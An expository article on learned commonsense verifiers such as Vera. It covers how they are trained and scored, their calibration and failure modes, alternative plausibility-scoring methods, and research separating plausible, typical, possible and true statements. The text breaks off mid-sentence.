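# Errors of learned commonsense verifiers on factual and physical claims

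## How a commonsense verifier is built and scored

A commonsense verifier is a model trained to read a statement about the everyday world and return a number for how likely that statement is to be true. It usually relies only on what it learned in training, without looking anything up. Researchers built such models mainly to catch mistakes in machine-written text. A language model, which produces text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, can write a fluent paragraph that contains an obvious absurdity.

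In one such absurdity, from February 2023, ChatGPT reportedly wrote that a marble would sink to the bottom of a bowl of mercury because it is much less dense than mercury. The marble is less dense, but that would make it float. *VERA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports that its verifier, Vera, gave the sentence a score of 0.04 out of 1 and gave a corrected version, in which the marble floats, 0.96. Vera was right both times. Accepting the first statement would have been a false accept, and rejecting the second would have been a false reject. The false reject is easy to imagine, because few people have ever seen a marble float on liquid metal.

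### Scores, thresholds and errors

The verifier gives each statement a plausibility score between 0 and 1 and accepts statements that score above a chosen threshold. Liu and colleagues use 0.5. Raising the threshold reduces false accepts but increases false rejects. No threshold eliminates both kinds of error if some false statements score higher than some true ones.

In an invented example, a verifier is given 1,000 statements, of which 900 are true and 100 are false. It accepts 810 of the true ones, so its coverage (the share of true statements accepted) is 90%, and it rejects 90 of the false ones. Its overall accuracy is 90%, but half of the 180 statements it rejects are true. This happens because the base rate, the share of false statements among all those the verifier receives, is only 10%. If half the statements were false, 90% of the same verifier's rejections would be correct.

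AUC, which needs no threshold, is the chance that a randomly drawn true item ranks above a randomly drawn false one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. A verifier can have a high AUC even when its verdicts are no better than guessing. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a small language model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from given premises, when exactly half of them did. The model answered yes every time, for an accuracy of 50%. But the margin by which it favoured "yes" over "no" tended to be wider for the valid conclusions, and that margin had an AUC of 0.89. Shifting the threshold by one fitted number raised accuracy to 81%. These were logic problems, not commonsense statements, but a commonsense verifier that accepts everything may likewise only have its threshold in the wrong place.

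Calibration is agreement between scores and frequencies, so that about 80% of the statements scored 0.8 are true. A language model in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) did badly at this. Of the forecasts it stated with 0.93 confidence, 70% turned out correct, and of those it stated at 0.75, only 44%. The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the $N$ scored statements into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ of similar score, takes the gap in each bin between the share of true statements and the average score, and averages the gaps by bin size:

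$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{share true in } B_m - \text{mean score in } B_m\,\bigr|$$

An ECE is not very informative without an AUC, because a verifier can have a low ECE without separating true statements from false ones. In the invented case above, a verifier that gave every statement 0.9 would have an ECE of zero but could not tell which statements were true. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) found something similar in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*. The confidence that models stated in words looked well calibrated because it clustered near the base rate. Agreement among repeated answers had a worse ECE but about twice the power to separate right answers from wrong ones.

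### How Vera was made

Liu and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Vera to score statements that meet five conditions. The statement must be in natural language, be declarative, make sense without further context, and have an objective label, correct or incorrect. Widely held knowledge of the world must also be enough, in principle, to settle it. This last condition excludes "Ljubljana is the capital of Slovenia", which is true but encyclopedic rather than widely held knowledge. Vera doesn't enforce these conditions and scores any text it gets, so Liu and colleagues suggest a separate guard to check whether a statement is in scope.

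Training needed millions of labeled statements, but people rarely write down common sense, let alone label it. So Liu and colleagues converted 19 existing sets of commonsense questions and two knowledge bases, which are large collections of short everyday facts, into about 7 million statements. A multiple-choice question with four answers becomes four statements, one true and three false, which they call a statement group. A yes/no question becomes a single statement. The question sets supplied about 400,000 statements and the knowledge bases about 6 million.

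The knowledge bases hold only true entries, so Liu and colleagues had to create false ones. They replaced the subject of each entry with three subjects drawn at random from the same collection, which might turn "rivers flow downhill" into "spoons flow downhill". They acknowledge that these falsehoods are fairly easy to spot and that some are true by accident. For about nine of the question sets, they also used a small language model to generate 50 answers to each question. They kept the three least probable as extra wrong answers, provided the model gave each a probability under 0.15, because inspection showed that answers above that threshold were too often plausible. Both methods therefore produce falsehoods that sound unlikely, so the harder, plausible-sounding ones had to come from the wrong answers that people wrote for the original exams.

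The model is the encoder, or reading half, of T5, an older Google language model. It has about 5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The encoder turns the statement into a list of numbers $h$, and a final layer reduces $h$ to a single number $z$, called the logit. The sigmoid function then converts the logit to a score between 0 and 1, $s = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A logit of zero gives a score of 0.5.

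Training adjusts the parameters to shrink a penalty with three parts. The binary loss treats each statement alone, with $y = 1$ for a true statement and $y = 0$ for a false one:

$$L_{\text{bin}} = -y \log s - (1-y)\log(1-s)$$

A false statement scored 0.04 costs about 0.04, and the same statement scored 0.96 costs about 3.2, so confident mistakes are expensive. The multi-class loss works inside a statement group, where $z_*$ is the logit of the one true statement and the sum runs over the whole group:

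$$L_{\text{mc}} = -\log \frac{e^{z_*}}{\sum_{c} e^{z_c}}$$

It pushes the true statement above its near-identical siblings. The contrastive loss acts on the representations $h$ before they become scores. For each statement it compares $P$, the other statements in the batch with the same label, with $N$, those with the opposite label:

$$L_{\text{ctr}} = -\log \frac{\sum_{k \in P} e^{\cos(h,\,h_k)/\tau}}{\sum_{k \in P \cup N} e^{\cos(h,\,h_k)/\tau}}$$

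$\cos$ measures how similar two representations are, and $\tau$, set to 0.05, controls how sensitive the loss is to small differences in similarity. The loss pulls true statements together and pushes false ones away, whatever their topic. The total loss is $L_{\text{bin}} + L_{\text{mc}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{ctr}}$.

Adding 5 to every logit in a group leaves the multi-class loss unchanged, because that loss depends only on the differences between logits. It therefore trains Vera to rank, and only the binary loss ties the score to an absolute level. The team's ablations, in which they retrained Vera with parts missing, are consistent with this. Removing the binary loss substantially lowered results on true/false questions, while the multi-class loss helped most on multiple choice. Removing the contrastive loss lowered results mainly on unfamiliar benchmarks.

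Training used the large, noisy material from the knowledge bases first, then the smaller, cleaner question sets. This worked better than training on either source alone or on the two mixed together.

Early versions of Vera were overconfident, and the team corrected this afterwards with temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a constant $T$ chosen to give the lowest ECE on held-out questions. For example, with $T = 2$, a logit of 4 becomes 2 and the score drops from 0.98 to 0.88. Because $T$ is positive, scaling doesn't change the order of the statements or any verdict at a threshold of 0.5, which depends only on the logit's sign. At a threshold of 0.9, however, the statement in this example would change from accept to reject.

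### What Vera scored

Liu and colleagues tested Vera on "seen" benchmarks, where it had trained on other questions from the same benchmark, and on "unseen" benchmarks, which it had not trained on at all. They split the unseen benchmarks by how closely their tasks resembled the training tasks.

| Average accuracy (%) | Seen | Unseen, similar task | Unseen, more distant task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 85.5 | 81.7 | 83.4 |
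| Flan-T5 | 79.5 | 77.6 | 78.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 75.4 | 71.0 | 78.9 |
| GPT-4 | 72.4 | 77.4 | 70.3 |
| ChatGPT | 62.1 | 61.2 | 62.8 |

The columns cover different questions, so only comparisons within a column are meaningful. The training data for Flan-T5, an instruction-trained version of T5, also included some of the benchmarks classed as unseen.

Liu and colleagues say that the GPT-4 row may understate the model's performance. OpenAI's interface did not provide token probabilities, so they recorded a "yes" as 1 and a "no" as 0, plus a little random noise to break ties. If GPT-4 said yes to two of four answers, chance decided between them. Most of the benchmarks are multiple choice (16 of the 17 seen ones), so this handicap arose often.

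It matters much less on plain true/false questions, where the order reverses. GPT-4 scored 81% against Vera's 68.6% on CommonsenseQA 2.0, 100% against 93.4% on a set about spatial relations, 70% against 65.1% on StrategyQA and 91% against 85.2% on CREAK. GPT-4's round figures suggest samples of around a hundred questions each, so any single gap could be luck, but GPT-4 led on all four sets. A verifier in use also has to judge one statement without seeing alternatives. Vera's 68.6% is therefore more informative about that task than its 85.5%, which mostly measures how often it ranked the right answer above the others.

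Calibration looked better, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of at most 3% on the true/false benchmarks and at most 8% on three collections of machine-written statements. The *Model Card for Vera* by Liu, Wang and colleagues accordingly says users can read the score as confidence that the statement is correct, but it also calls Vera a research prototype and warns against using it for critical decisions.

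A verifier's score can be read as the probability that a statement is true only while the proportion of true statements stays the same. The true/false benchmarks are split about evenly between true and false statements. If a score of 0.8 is exactly right on that mix, a statement with that score has 4 to 1 odds of being true. If nine statements in ten were true and nothing else changed, the same score would correspond to odds of 36 to 1, or a probability of 97%. Two of the three machine-written collections contain far more true statements than false ones, which may partly explain the larger error there.

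Vera proved useful as a filter. In one set-up, a language model writes background knowledge for a separate question-answering model. GPT-3's unfiltered knowledge raised the answering model's average accuracy from 60.5% to 67.4%, and keeping only the statements that Vera scored above 0.5 raised it to 70.7%. In a small trial, Vera also detected many published examples of ChatGPT's mistakes.

### Other ways to get a score

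Unlike Vera, a fact verifier finds documents and checks whether they support the claim. Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr (2025) explain in *Commonsense on Demand* that this suits common sense poorly because the knowledge is implicit and people seldom write it down, so there is no trusted text to check against. They instead used a judge model, which is a general model prompted to act as a verifier. Their judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated machine-written commonsense principles from 1 to 10, and only a 9 or 10 counted as correct. On everyday image captions, 64% of one model's principles passed and 44% of another's. However, they prompted Claude to rate how helpful each principle was for an inference problem and gave it the problem's right answer, so the ratings mix truth with usefulness.

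Baghel, Chrabaszcz and colleagues name three ways to score the plausibility of a single statement in *STRIVE* (2026): the probability a language model gives to the sentence, a direct judgment from a prompted model, and a dedicated estimator such as Vera. Sentence probability requires the fewest resources, but it is an imperfect measure of plausibility because length or odd wording can lower it and stock phrases can raise it. Liu and colleagues ran all three on the same 16 multiple-choice benchmarks. Ranking answers by GPT-3.5's sentence probability gave 66.0% accuracy. Asking the same model "is this statement correct?" and comparing the strength of its "yes" and "no" gave 76.3%, and Vera reached 86.6%. GPT-3.5's sentence probabilities evidently did not reflect all the knowledge in the model. Vera's further lead is partly due to its training on those same question sets.

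Cui, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Commonsense Plausibility through Semantic Shifts*, propose ComPaSS, a method that requires no training and doesn't ask the model a question. It starts from a bare sentence, such as "There is a penguin", and adds a detail to make "There is a black penguin" or "There is a green penguin". An existing model turns each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and ComPaSS measures how similar each new list is to the original. Adding "black" changes the meaning little because "penguin" already mostly implies it. Adding "green" changes it more, so ComPaSS ranks the green penguin as less plausible.

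Cui and colleagues tested this on the colours, shapes and materials of common objects and on 55 open-ended everyday questions, and compared the rankings with human ones by rank correlation (100 for perfect agreement, 0 for none). With a model trained on both images and text, ComPaSS scored 62.9 on a set of object colours, against 58.9 for Vera, and 48.1 on shapes, against 30.3. The images seem to help because people write "black sheep" far more often than they write that sheep are white, and a model trained only on text learns that imbalance, while photographs mostly show white sheep. On the open-ended questions, the same image-and-text model scored 41.5, below Vera's 45.8, and ComPaSS got its best result, 49.0, with a text model.

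ComPaSS also needs a model whose representations capture fine differences. With an ordinary RoBERTa, a small text model, it did worse than plain sentence probability on three of the four object tests. Its larger limitation is that it only ranks details by plausibility. Cui and colleagues found no threshold distance at which a detail stops being plausible, so ComPaSS cannot accept or reject the marble.

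### What does the job now

The Vera system is obsolete. It is built on a language model that predates ChatGPT, and general models that need no special training have replaced it. Since 2023, the changes have mostly been in how people obtain a score from these models.

The simplest method is to ask for a number. Ghosh and colleagues found this unstable, with slightly different wordings of the request giving scores that barely correlate. It is also coarse. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, report that ordinary judge models gave two attempts at a computer task the same score in 27% of comparisons, which is the tie problem that handicapped GPT-4 in Vera's table. Their remedy is to read the probabilities the model assigns to every possible score and take the average:

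$$R = \sum_{g} p(v_g)\,\phi(v_g)$$

where $p(v_g)$ is the probability of score token $v_g$ and $\phi(v_g)$ its numerical value. A model torn 60 to 40 between 15 and 16 then yields 15.4 instead of 15. Reading 20 score levels in this way instead of one raised the share of correct comparisons from 73.1% to 77.5%. Those were coding-agent tasks, though, and a gain in telling two long pieces of work apart may not carry over to a one-line claim about marbles.

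TypeSafe AI opened early access to Jev, a commercial product for the same purpose, on 15 September 2026, according to techtrenches.dev's *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence*. Jev takes a situation and a question and returns probabilities over fixed answers, without writing any text. Thoughtworks' *Jev and the rise of decision models* describes its "noul" mode as amounting to a true-or-false judgment with a confidence attached. This is the same kind of output Vera gives, but for any question the user defines. The developer says Jev does not count reliably and loses accuracy on questions that take several steps.

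Jev's workings are secret, but Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, show that an ordinary open model can do much the same. They list the options in the prompt, have the model begin its reply with "Best answer: [", and compare the probabilities of the numbers that could come next. Without further training, Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, scored 81.4% on the 231 public questions of JevBench, a test set for decision models, with an ECE of 0.057. Fine-tuning it only on questions about what a user wants lowered its accuracy to 74.9%, while the best method raised it to 84.0%. A 0.6-billion-parameter model began at 56.7% with an ECE of 0.278, and fine-tuning on a mix of intent, reasoning and long-text questions reduced the ECE to about 0.12. Special training of the kind Vera needed therefore still improves weak models' scores, but it adds only a little to a stronger model and can make it worse.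 Letting the 4-billion-parameter model reason before answering helped far more, raising its accuracy to 94.8%.

Showing the model all the options at once also helps. Systems that score each option alone did about 5 points worse on JevBench with the same underlying model. Liu and colleagues found a smaller gap in 2023, when a copy of their model trained to choose among answers beat Vera by 1.5 points on multiple choice. A verifier given a single statement has nothing to compare it with unless someone also supplies the opposite statement.

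*Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 methods of checking factual claims on nine collections of claims, using three small open models. Sentence probability had an average AUC of 0.69. Prompting the model for a verdict gave 0.72, and the best classifier trained on the model's internal states gave 0.73. Adding web search to the prompted verdict raised it to 0.78. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, reached 0.84 without search. Many of these claims are encyclopedic, the kind Vera's scope rules out, so the gain from search probably overstates how much search would help with common sense. The gain from a larger model is more likely to carry over. Some systems use both memory and search. The fact checker in *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) answers from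 the model's own knowledge when the model's confidence is high and its explanations are consistent, and otherwise retrieves evidence.

The best judge models come close to human agreement on everyday events, except near the borderline between plausible and implausible. Baghel and colleagues had eight psycholinguistics students rate 120 sentences that differed only in who performs the action, such as a goalie, a referee, a hockey player or a ballerina catching a soccer ball on the pitch. Of six judge models, only GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with each other. On the implausible events nearest the borderline, such as the hockey player catching the ball, the best judge reached 57% accuracy. The students also disagreed most near the borderline, so part of the shortfall may come from the question itself.

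Neither Li and Wagle nor Kwok and colleagues compared their methods with Vera, so the case that it has been overtaken rests more on breadth and convenience than on direct comparison. Li and Wagle used three of the benchmarks on which Vera had been tested. On one of them, WinoGrande, where the task is to work out which of two things an ambiguous sentence refers to, Vera scored 92.4% in 2023 and the untrained Qwen model scored 66.2% in 2026. Vera, unlike Qwen in that test, had been trained on WinoGrande's training questions.

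## Plausible, typical, possible and true

A plausibility score should express confidence that a statement is true, but in practice it can follow any of four properties that usually go together. A statement is true if the world is as it describes. An event is possible if the laws of nature and the character of the things involved allow it, and typical to the degree that it is usual. A statement is plausible to the degree that it fits what a judge already knows. Baghel and colleagues define event plausibility similarly, as how well the whole situation accords with knowledge of events and of the ordinary world. Plausibility therefore depends partly on the judge. Someone who has only ever dropped marbles into water will find it plausible that a marble sinks in mercury, although it actually floats.

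"People wash their hair with shampoo" is true because it is typical. But something can be possible without being typical, as in a story that the psychologists Glenberg and Robertson used in 2000 and that *Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) retells. Marissa forgets her pillow on a camping trip and fills an old sweater with clothes, leaves or water instead. Clothes are the typical choice. Leaves are atypical but possible, and water is impossible because it would run out through the wool. People rated leaves as much more sensible than water, although most of them had probably never slept on a sweater full of leaves.

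Suppose Marissa really did use leaves. "She filled the sweater with clothes" is then typical, possible and highly plausible, but false, while the odd-sounding sentence is true. Common sense isn't enough to tell which sentence is true, because that depends on what happened on one camping trip.

The words in a sentence can be closely related even when the event it describes is impossible. "The cure for the disease was discovered by the medication" stays on the topic of medicine, but medications don't discover anything. Replacing "medication" with "guest" introduces a word unrelated to that topic, but the sentence then describes something that could happen.

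A model can do well on ordinary examples by tracking any of these properties, because everyday actions are usually possible, often typical, and easy to describe in words that commonly appear together. Some benchmarks even reward models for confusing the properties. Michaelov and colleagues give an example from HellaSwag, a widely used benchmark, in which a woman is trying to wash a dog. The correct continuation is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. One of the wrong continuations is that she gets into the bathtub with the dog, which is also possible. A verifier trained on such labels would learn to give unusual events lower scores.

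### Typicality and relatedness in sentence probability

Much of the evidence on these distinctions comes from base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions or answer questions. Researchers usually test these models with minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one small respect, and check which sentence the model gives the higher probability.

In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2023) paired sentences with versions that swapped who does what to whom. Some swaps made the event impossible ("The teacher bought the laptop" became "The laptop bought the teacher"), while others made it only unlikely ("The nanny tutored the boy" became "The boy tutored the nanny"). Five models, from BERT (2018) to the 30-billion-parameter MPT (2023), scored the original sentence higher in 93% to 98% of the 128 pairs with an impossible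 swap, but in only 74% to 84% of the 129 pairs with an unlikely one. Averaged human ratings were higher for the original in 100% and 95% of these pairs, respectively.

Part of that gap reflects the difficulty of the question. On a scale from 0 to 1, people rated the impossible swaps 0.78 lower than the originals on average, and the unlikely swaps only 0.38 lower. But people lost only 5 points of accuracy on the harder pairs, while the models lost 18 on average. Larger models did better on the unlikely swaps but did not close the gap.

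These are rankings within pairs, but a verifier has to score one sentence at a time. When Kauf and colleagues compared the models' scores for individual sentences with human ratings, the correlation averaged 0.59 for the teacher-and-laptop sentences and 0.17 for the nanny-and-boy sentences. So the raw score is nearly useless as a measure of plausibility when every event is possible and only its likelihood varies, even though the same models rank three pairs in four correctly.

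In all of these pairs, the better sentence is also a typical one, so a model that tracked only typicality could pass. Michaelov and colleagues removed this shortcut. They took English sentences from an earlier psychology experiment, each with five endings that varied in possibility, typicality and relatedness. In one sentence, the cure for the disease is discovered by the doctor (possible, typical, related), the patient (possible, atypical, related), the guest (possible, atypical, unrelated), the medication (impossible, related) or the stamp (impossible, unrelated). Each comparison used 154 pairs. The models were base models from ten families, including Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Mistral NeMo. The paper gives the number of models as 35 in its text, but its table of English scores lists 40.

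The table gives the share of pairs in which a model gave the possible sentence the higher probability, averaged over those 40 models.

| Possible ending | Impossible ending | Average accuracy (%) | Lowest and highest model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | stamp | 99 | 96–100 |
| doctor | medication | 93 | 86–98 |
| patient | stamp | 95 | 87–99 |
| patient | medication | 75 | 69–79 |
| guest | stamp | 78 | 68–85 |
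| guest | medication | 32 | 17–43 |

The last row includes pairs such as "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer" and the same sentence ending in "the brake". Chance is 50%, but the models averaged 32% and none reached chance, which means that they systematically ranked the impossible sentence above the possible one.

In the middle rows, where both endings fit the topic or neither does, the models choose the possible sentence about three times in four. They evidently have some information about what is possible, but a difference in relatedness can outweigh it. Typicality also matters. When the alternative is the medication, replacing the doctor with the patient, also a related word, lowers the score by 18 points.

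A regression on the English pairs, which estimates each factor's effect while holding the others constant, supports this reading. Accuracy rose when the possible word was more typical or more related to its context, and fell when the impossible word was. Word frequency had the strongest statistical effect, though. Common words get higher probabilities whether or not the sentence makes sense.

The Mandarin results look similar but deserve less weight. There were 57 pairs, and the 25 models trained on Mandarin scored between 22% and 50% when the possible sentence used an unrelated word and the impossible one used a related word. But they averaged only about 55% when both words were unrelated, so relatedness can't be the whole problem. Unlike the researchers who wrote the English sentences, those who wrote the Mandarin ones did not report checking them with human raters, and one sentence labeled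 possible translates as a student hanging a math problem.

Increasing model size did not help. Michaelov and colleagues followed ten models of the Pythia family, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, through training. The largest model's score rose from 44% before training to 100% at the end on doctor against stamp, but fell from 46% to 29% on guest against medication. In ordinary text a related word usually is the better guess, so more training can strengthen a model's reliance on relatedness, which misleads it here. However, no model in the study had more than 14 billion parameters, and today's leading models are much larger.

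All the impossible sentences in that study also fail in the same way, with a lifeless thing doing what only a living one can do. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, cover physical impossibility. They wrote 70 event descriptions with four endings each. One can bake a cake inside an oven (probable), an airfryer (improbable), a freezer (impossible) or a sigh (inconceivable, because a sigh has no inside in any imaginable world). For each ending $c$ after the opening words $p$, they measured surprisal, which is high when the model finds the ending unexpected:

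$$S(c \mid p) = -\log P(c \mid p)$$

In five models, from the smallest GPT-2 to Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, average surprisal rose as expected from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable endings. Word frequency can't explain this, since the inconceivable endings were the most common words of the four. A baseline that used only counts of word sequences in 2.6 trillion tokens of text failed to separate the four categories. Base models therefore learn something about physical possibility from text. This is compatible with the guest and medication examples, because Hu and colleagues did not put relatedness and possibility in conflict, and an average over 70 items can be in the right order even when many individual pairs are not. In the one model they followed through training, the distinction between improbable and impossible was among the last to appear.

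People are also unsure where to draw that line. When 149 participants sorted the same descriptions, they agreed with the researchers' labels for 96% of the probable events but only 55% of the improbable and 63% of the impossible ones. They called 7% of the improbable events impossible and 12% of the impossible ones improbable. A verifier that matched the researchers' labels perfectly would therefore still disagree with people about some events.

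Another 50 participants rated how likely each event was on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages were 92 for probable events, 46 for improbable ones, 5 for impossible ones and 4 for inconceivable ones. A verifier whose scores matched these ratings would reject the average improbable event at the usual threshold of 0.5. To accept everything possible, it would need a lower threshold, somewhere between 0.05 and 0.46, and it would then also accept many possible events that didn't happen.

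### Reporting bias

A sentence's probability depends on what people write, and people tend to leave out what is ordinary. Gordon and Van Durme (2013) called this reporting bias. For example, writers mention a banana's colour mostly when it is notable. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) point out that "green banana" is much more frequent than "yellow banana" in Google's collection of digitised books. When they asked RoBERTa, a small model, to complete a sentence about the colour of most bananas, its first choice was green.

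Models learn how typical something is in text, which can differ from how typical it is in life, and this complicates the idea that they prefer the typical. Doctors discover cures more often than guests do, both in text and in life. But bananas are yellow more often than text suggests, because people seldom bother to mention it. A verifier that inherited this bias could underrate ordinary truths and overrate striking exceptions.

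In 2022, researchers still disagreed about whether the bias fades as models grow. Three earlier studies suggested that it did not, according to Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues. Shwartz and Choi (2020) found that language models overestimate rare events and actions. Paik and colleagues (2021) found that models were no better than simple counts of word pairs at naming the typical colours of objects. Zhang and colleagues (2022) extended the test to other visible properties and found no benefit from larger models. But most of the models in these studies had only several hundred million parameters.

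Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues repeated the colour test on models with up to 540 billion parameters. The test covers 521 objects and 11 colours, and a model scores a point when the colour it rates most probable is the one people most often choose. Counts from Google's books scored 36%, and the small models of the earlier study scored between 32% and 38%. The largest GPT-3 reached 63% and Google's PaLM 65%, both after seeing five solved examples. On the 198 objects with a single typical colour, such as carrots, both passed 80%, against 44% for the counts. PaLM's few errors on these objects mostly came from ambiguous questions. The colour rankings of the 8-billion-parameter PaLM correlated better with the book counts than with human judgments (62 against 53, where 100 is perfect), while those of the largest PaLM correlated better with human judgments (66 against 60).

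The evidence on colour favours fading, and models have grown much more capable since. There are two reasons not to generalise too far. The counts covered only colours directly next to the object's name, so the large models may have learned the answer from longer passages that state it. Without the solved examples, PaLM scored only 43%, so much of what it had learned showed only when the prompt made the task clear.

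That second point may also explain why size helps with bananas but not with the guest and the medication. The colour prompt calls for something true of most bananas, and all eleven answers are colours, so none is much more related to the prompt than the others. The sentence about the cure has no such requirement, so the model can continue with whatever fits the topic.

### From probability to verdict

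The main objection to all this evidence is that a sentence's probability estimates how likely someone is to write the sentence, not whether its claim is correct. Nobody asked the models whether a brake can issue a parking ticket, which is the kind of question a verifier has to answer. Michaelov and colleagues chose base models because they wanted to study what the models use in prediction, not how well they answer questions. The gap between prediction and question answering can be large, as it was for GPT-3.5 in the Vera team's comparison.

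Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, tested the objection by looking inside the models. As a model reads a sentence, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. They took the list at the final full stop for pairs of sentences from different categories, such as a possible event and an impossible one, subtracted one list from the other, and averaged the differences over $n$ pairs:

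$$\bar{v} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i^{+} - r_i^{-}\right)$$

Here $r_i^{+}$ and $r_i^{-}$ are the lists for the two sentences of pair $i$. The result, $\bar{v}$, is a direction in the model's internal space from one category toward the other. To classify a new pair, one multiplies each sentence's list by $\bar{v}$, entry by entry, adds up the products and checks which sentence has the larger total.

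Lepori and colleagues used sentences from *Shades of Zero* to find their directions, then tested them on three other collections. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions matched or beat sentence probability for every pair of categories. One collection contained the sentences that Michaelov and colleagues had used. On the hardest pairs, which compared an unrelated possible word with a related impossible one, sentence probability was again systematically wrong, while the directions reliably separated the two. The models included Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, which had performed worst in the earlier study, at 17%. Results were mixed for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

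The directions also matched human opinion more closely than sentence probabilities did. Lepori and colleagues used the directions to predict what share of people would call an event possible. For cleaning a cloud, 5% of people said yes, while the prediction was 9% from Gemma's directions and 57% from its sentence probabilities. For staying awake for five years, 5% again said yes, and the predictions were 25% and 60%. The predictions from sentence probabilities were nearly the same for five hours, five days and five years. These are selected examples, but the directions also did better over the full sets.

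Base models can therefore represent a distinction even when their predictions go against it. This is encouraging for trained verifiers, because Vera's final layer also computes its score from an internal vector. But what that score measures still depends on the training labels. Training on exams that mark unusual answers as wrong would produce a direction for typicality, even if the model represents possibility well. Neither a typicality direction nor a possibility direction measures truth, since only one of clothes and leaves was put into the sweater, although both were possible.

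Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Truth in Contrast*, keep sentence probability but try to subtract whatever has nothing to do with truth. They measure how probable a claim $y$ is after an introduction that announces a factual statement, $q_1(y)$, and after one that announces a non-factual statement, $q_0(y)$. The evidence for the claim is the difference:

$$\hat{E}(y) = \log q_1(y) - \log q_0(y)$$

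Common words and familiar phrases should raise both terms about equally and cancel out, and the same should hold for related words. To get a probability, they add the log-odds that a claim is true before anyone has read it and apply the sigmoid function $\sigma$:

$$\hat{\eta}(y) = \sigma\!\left(\hat{E}(y) + \log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0}\right)$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_0$ are the shares of true and false claims. Srey and colleagues also work out how much the cancellation can help. Suppose that each log-probability misses its ideal value by an error with the same average and the same standard deviation $s$, that the two errors have correlation $\rho$, and that the shares of true and false claims are right. The difference then has an error with standard deviation $s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so the calibration error (here a root-mean-square gap, slightly different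 from the ECE) is at most

$$\frac{s}{2\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

If the two errors always coincide, $\rho$ is 1 and the bound is zero. Whether they do coincide is a question for experiment.

The experiment tested 24 models with up to 14 billion parameters on 48,680 short true and false statements in eight languages. Averaged over languages, a statement's probability had an AUC of 0.63 after the factual introduction and 0.60 after the non-factual one. The difference between the two probabilities had an AUC of 0.69. Asking the model directly whether the statement was true, and comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False", also gave 0.69. In English, the difference did somewhat better than the direct question, with an AUC of 0.78 against 0.74.

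This supports the objection, within limits. Raw probability understates how well a model can separate true statements from false ones, and either remedy improves on it by about the same amount. But an AUC of 0.69 means that nearly a third of true-false pairs are still ranked in the wrong order. The method can reasonably be expected to cancel the effect of relatedness, but Srey and colleagues did not test it on cases where relatedness and possibility conflict. The contrast may also fail on popular misconceptions, which could be more probable after the factual introduction because people who repeat them present them as fact.

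Two further results matter for using the number as a confidence. In Hindi and Thai the contrast had AUCs of only 0.58 and 0.60, but its ECE was lower than in any other language because the scores clustered near the middle. Calibration also depends heavily on the base rate. With equal numbers of true and false claims, the ECE was about 0.1. It rose to as much as 0.4 when the numbers were unequal but the formula still assumed an even split. Putting the correct shares into the formula lowered it to as little as 0.04 without changing the ranking of the claims.

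The remaining test of the objection is to ask a strong model directly for a verdict, as Baghel and colleagues did with their four soccer-ball catchers, from goalie to ballerina. GPT-5.1 sorted such sentences into four levels of plausibility, and its agreement with the human raters was 0.530 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The raters' agreement with each other was 0.529. Verdicts from a current model are clearly much better than sentence probability, and more reasoning generally improved them. Events like the hockey player's remain difficult, and the best judge scored only 57% on them.

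That figure is hard to attribute to ignorance of the world. Human raters gave events like the hockey player's an average of 2.58 on a scale from 1 (clearly plausible) to 4 (clearly implausible), close to the midpoint. Baghel and colleagues describe the four levels as targets for designing experiments, not as natural categories. They instruct the judge to rate an actor "somewhat" rather than "clearly" implausible only if the actor shares at least two of five features, such as setting or tools, with the typical actor. A judge could know a lot about hockey players and still apply that rule differently.

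All four events are also possible. A hockey player or a ballerina can catch a soccer ball, and the raters were asked how well the event fits expectations. "Implausible" is therefore the wrong answer for all four if the user of a verifier wants to know whether an event could happen. Whether it did happen can't be determined from the sentence alone. The prompt or the training labels have to specify which question the verifier should answer.

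## Accepting plausible falsehoods

A false accept occurs when a false statement scores above the threshold. This can happen in at least three ways. The training text may repeat the falsehood, as it does with popular misconceptions. The most prominent part of a claim may be right while a minor part is wrong. Or the claim may be the conclusion of an argument that skips a step. Better world knowledge would help with misconceptions, but a well-informed verifier can still overlook a wrong detail or a missing step.

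### Vera on ChatGPT's mistakes

Liu and colleagues, who built Vera, collected 27 commonsense mistakes by ChatGPT that people had reported online, and wrote a correct version of each. Vera detected the false statements with a precision of 91% and a recall of 74%. Recall is the share of the false statements that Vera rejected, and precision is the share of its rejections that were right. Since 74% of 27 is 20, Vera caught 20 mistakes and accepted 7. If 20 right rejections make up 91% of all its rejections, there were 22 in total, so Vera also rejected 2 true statements:

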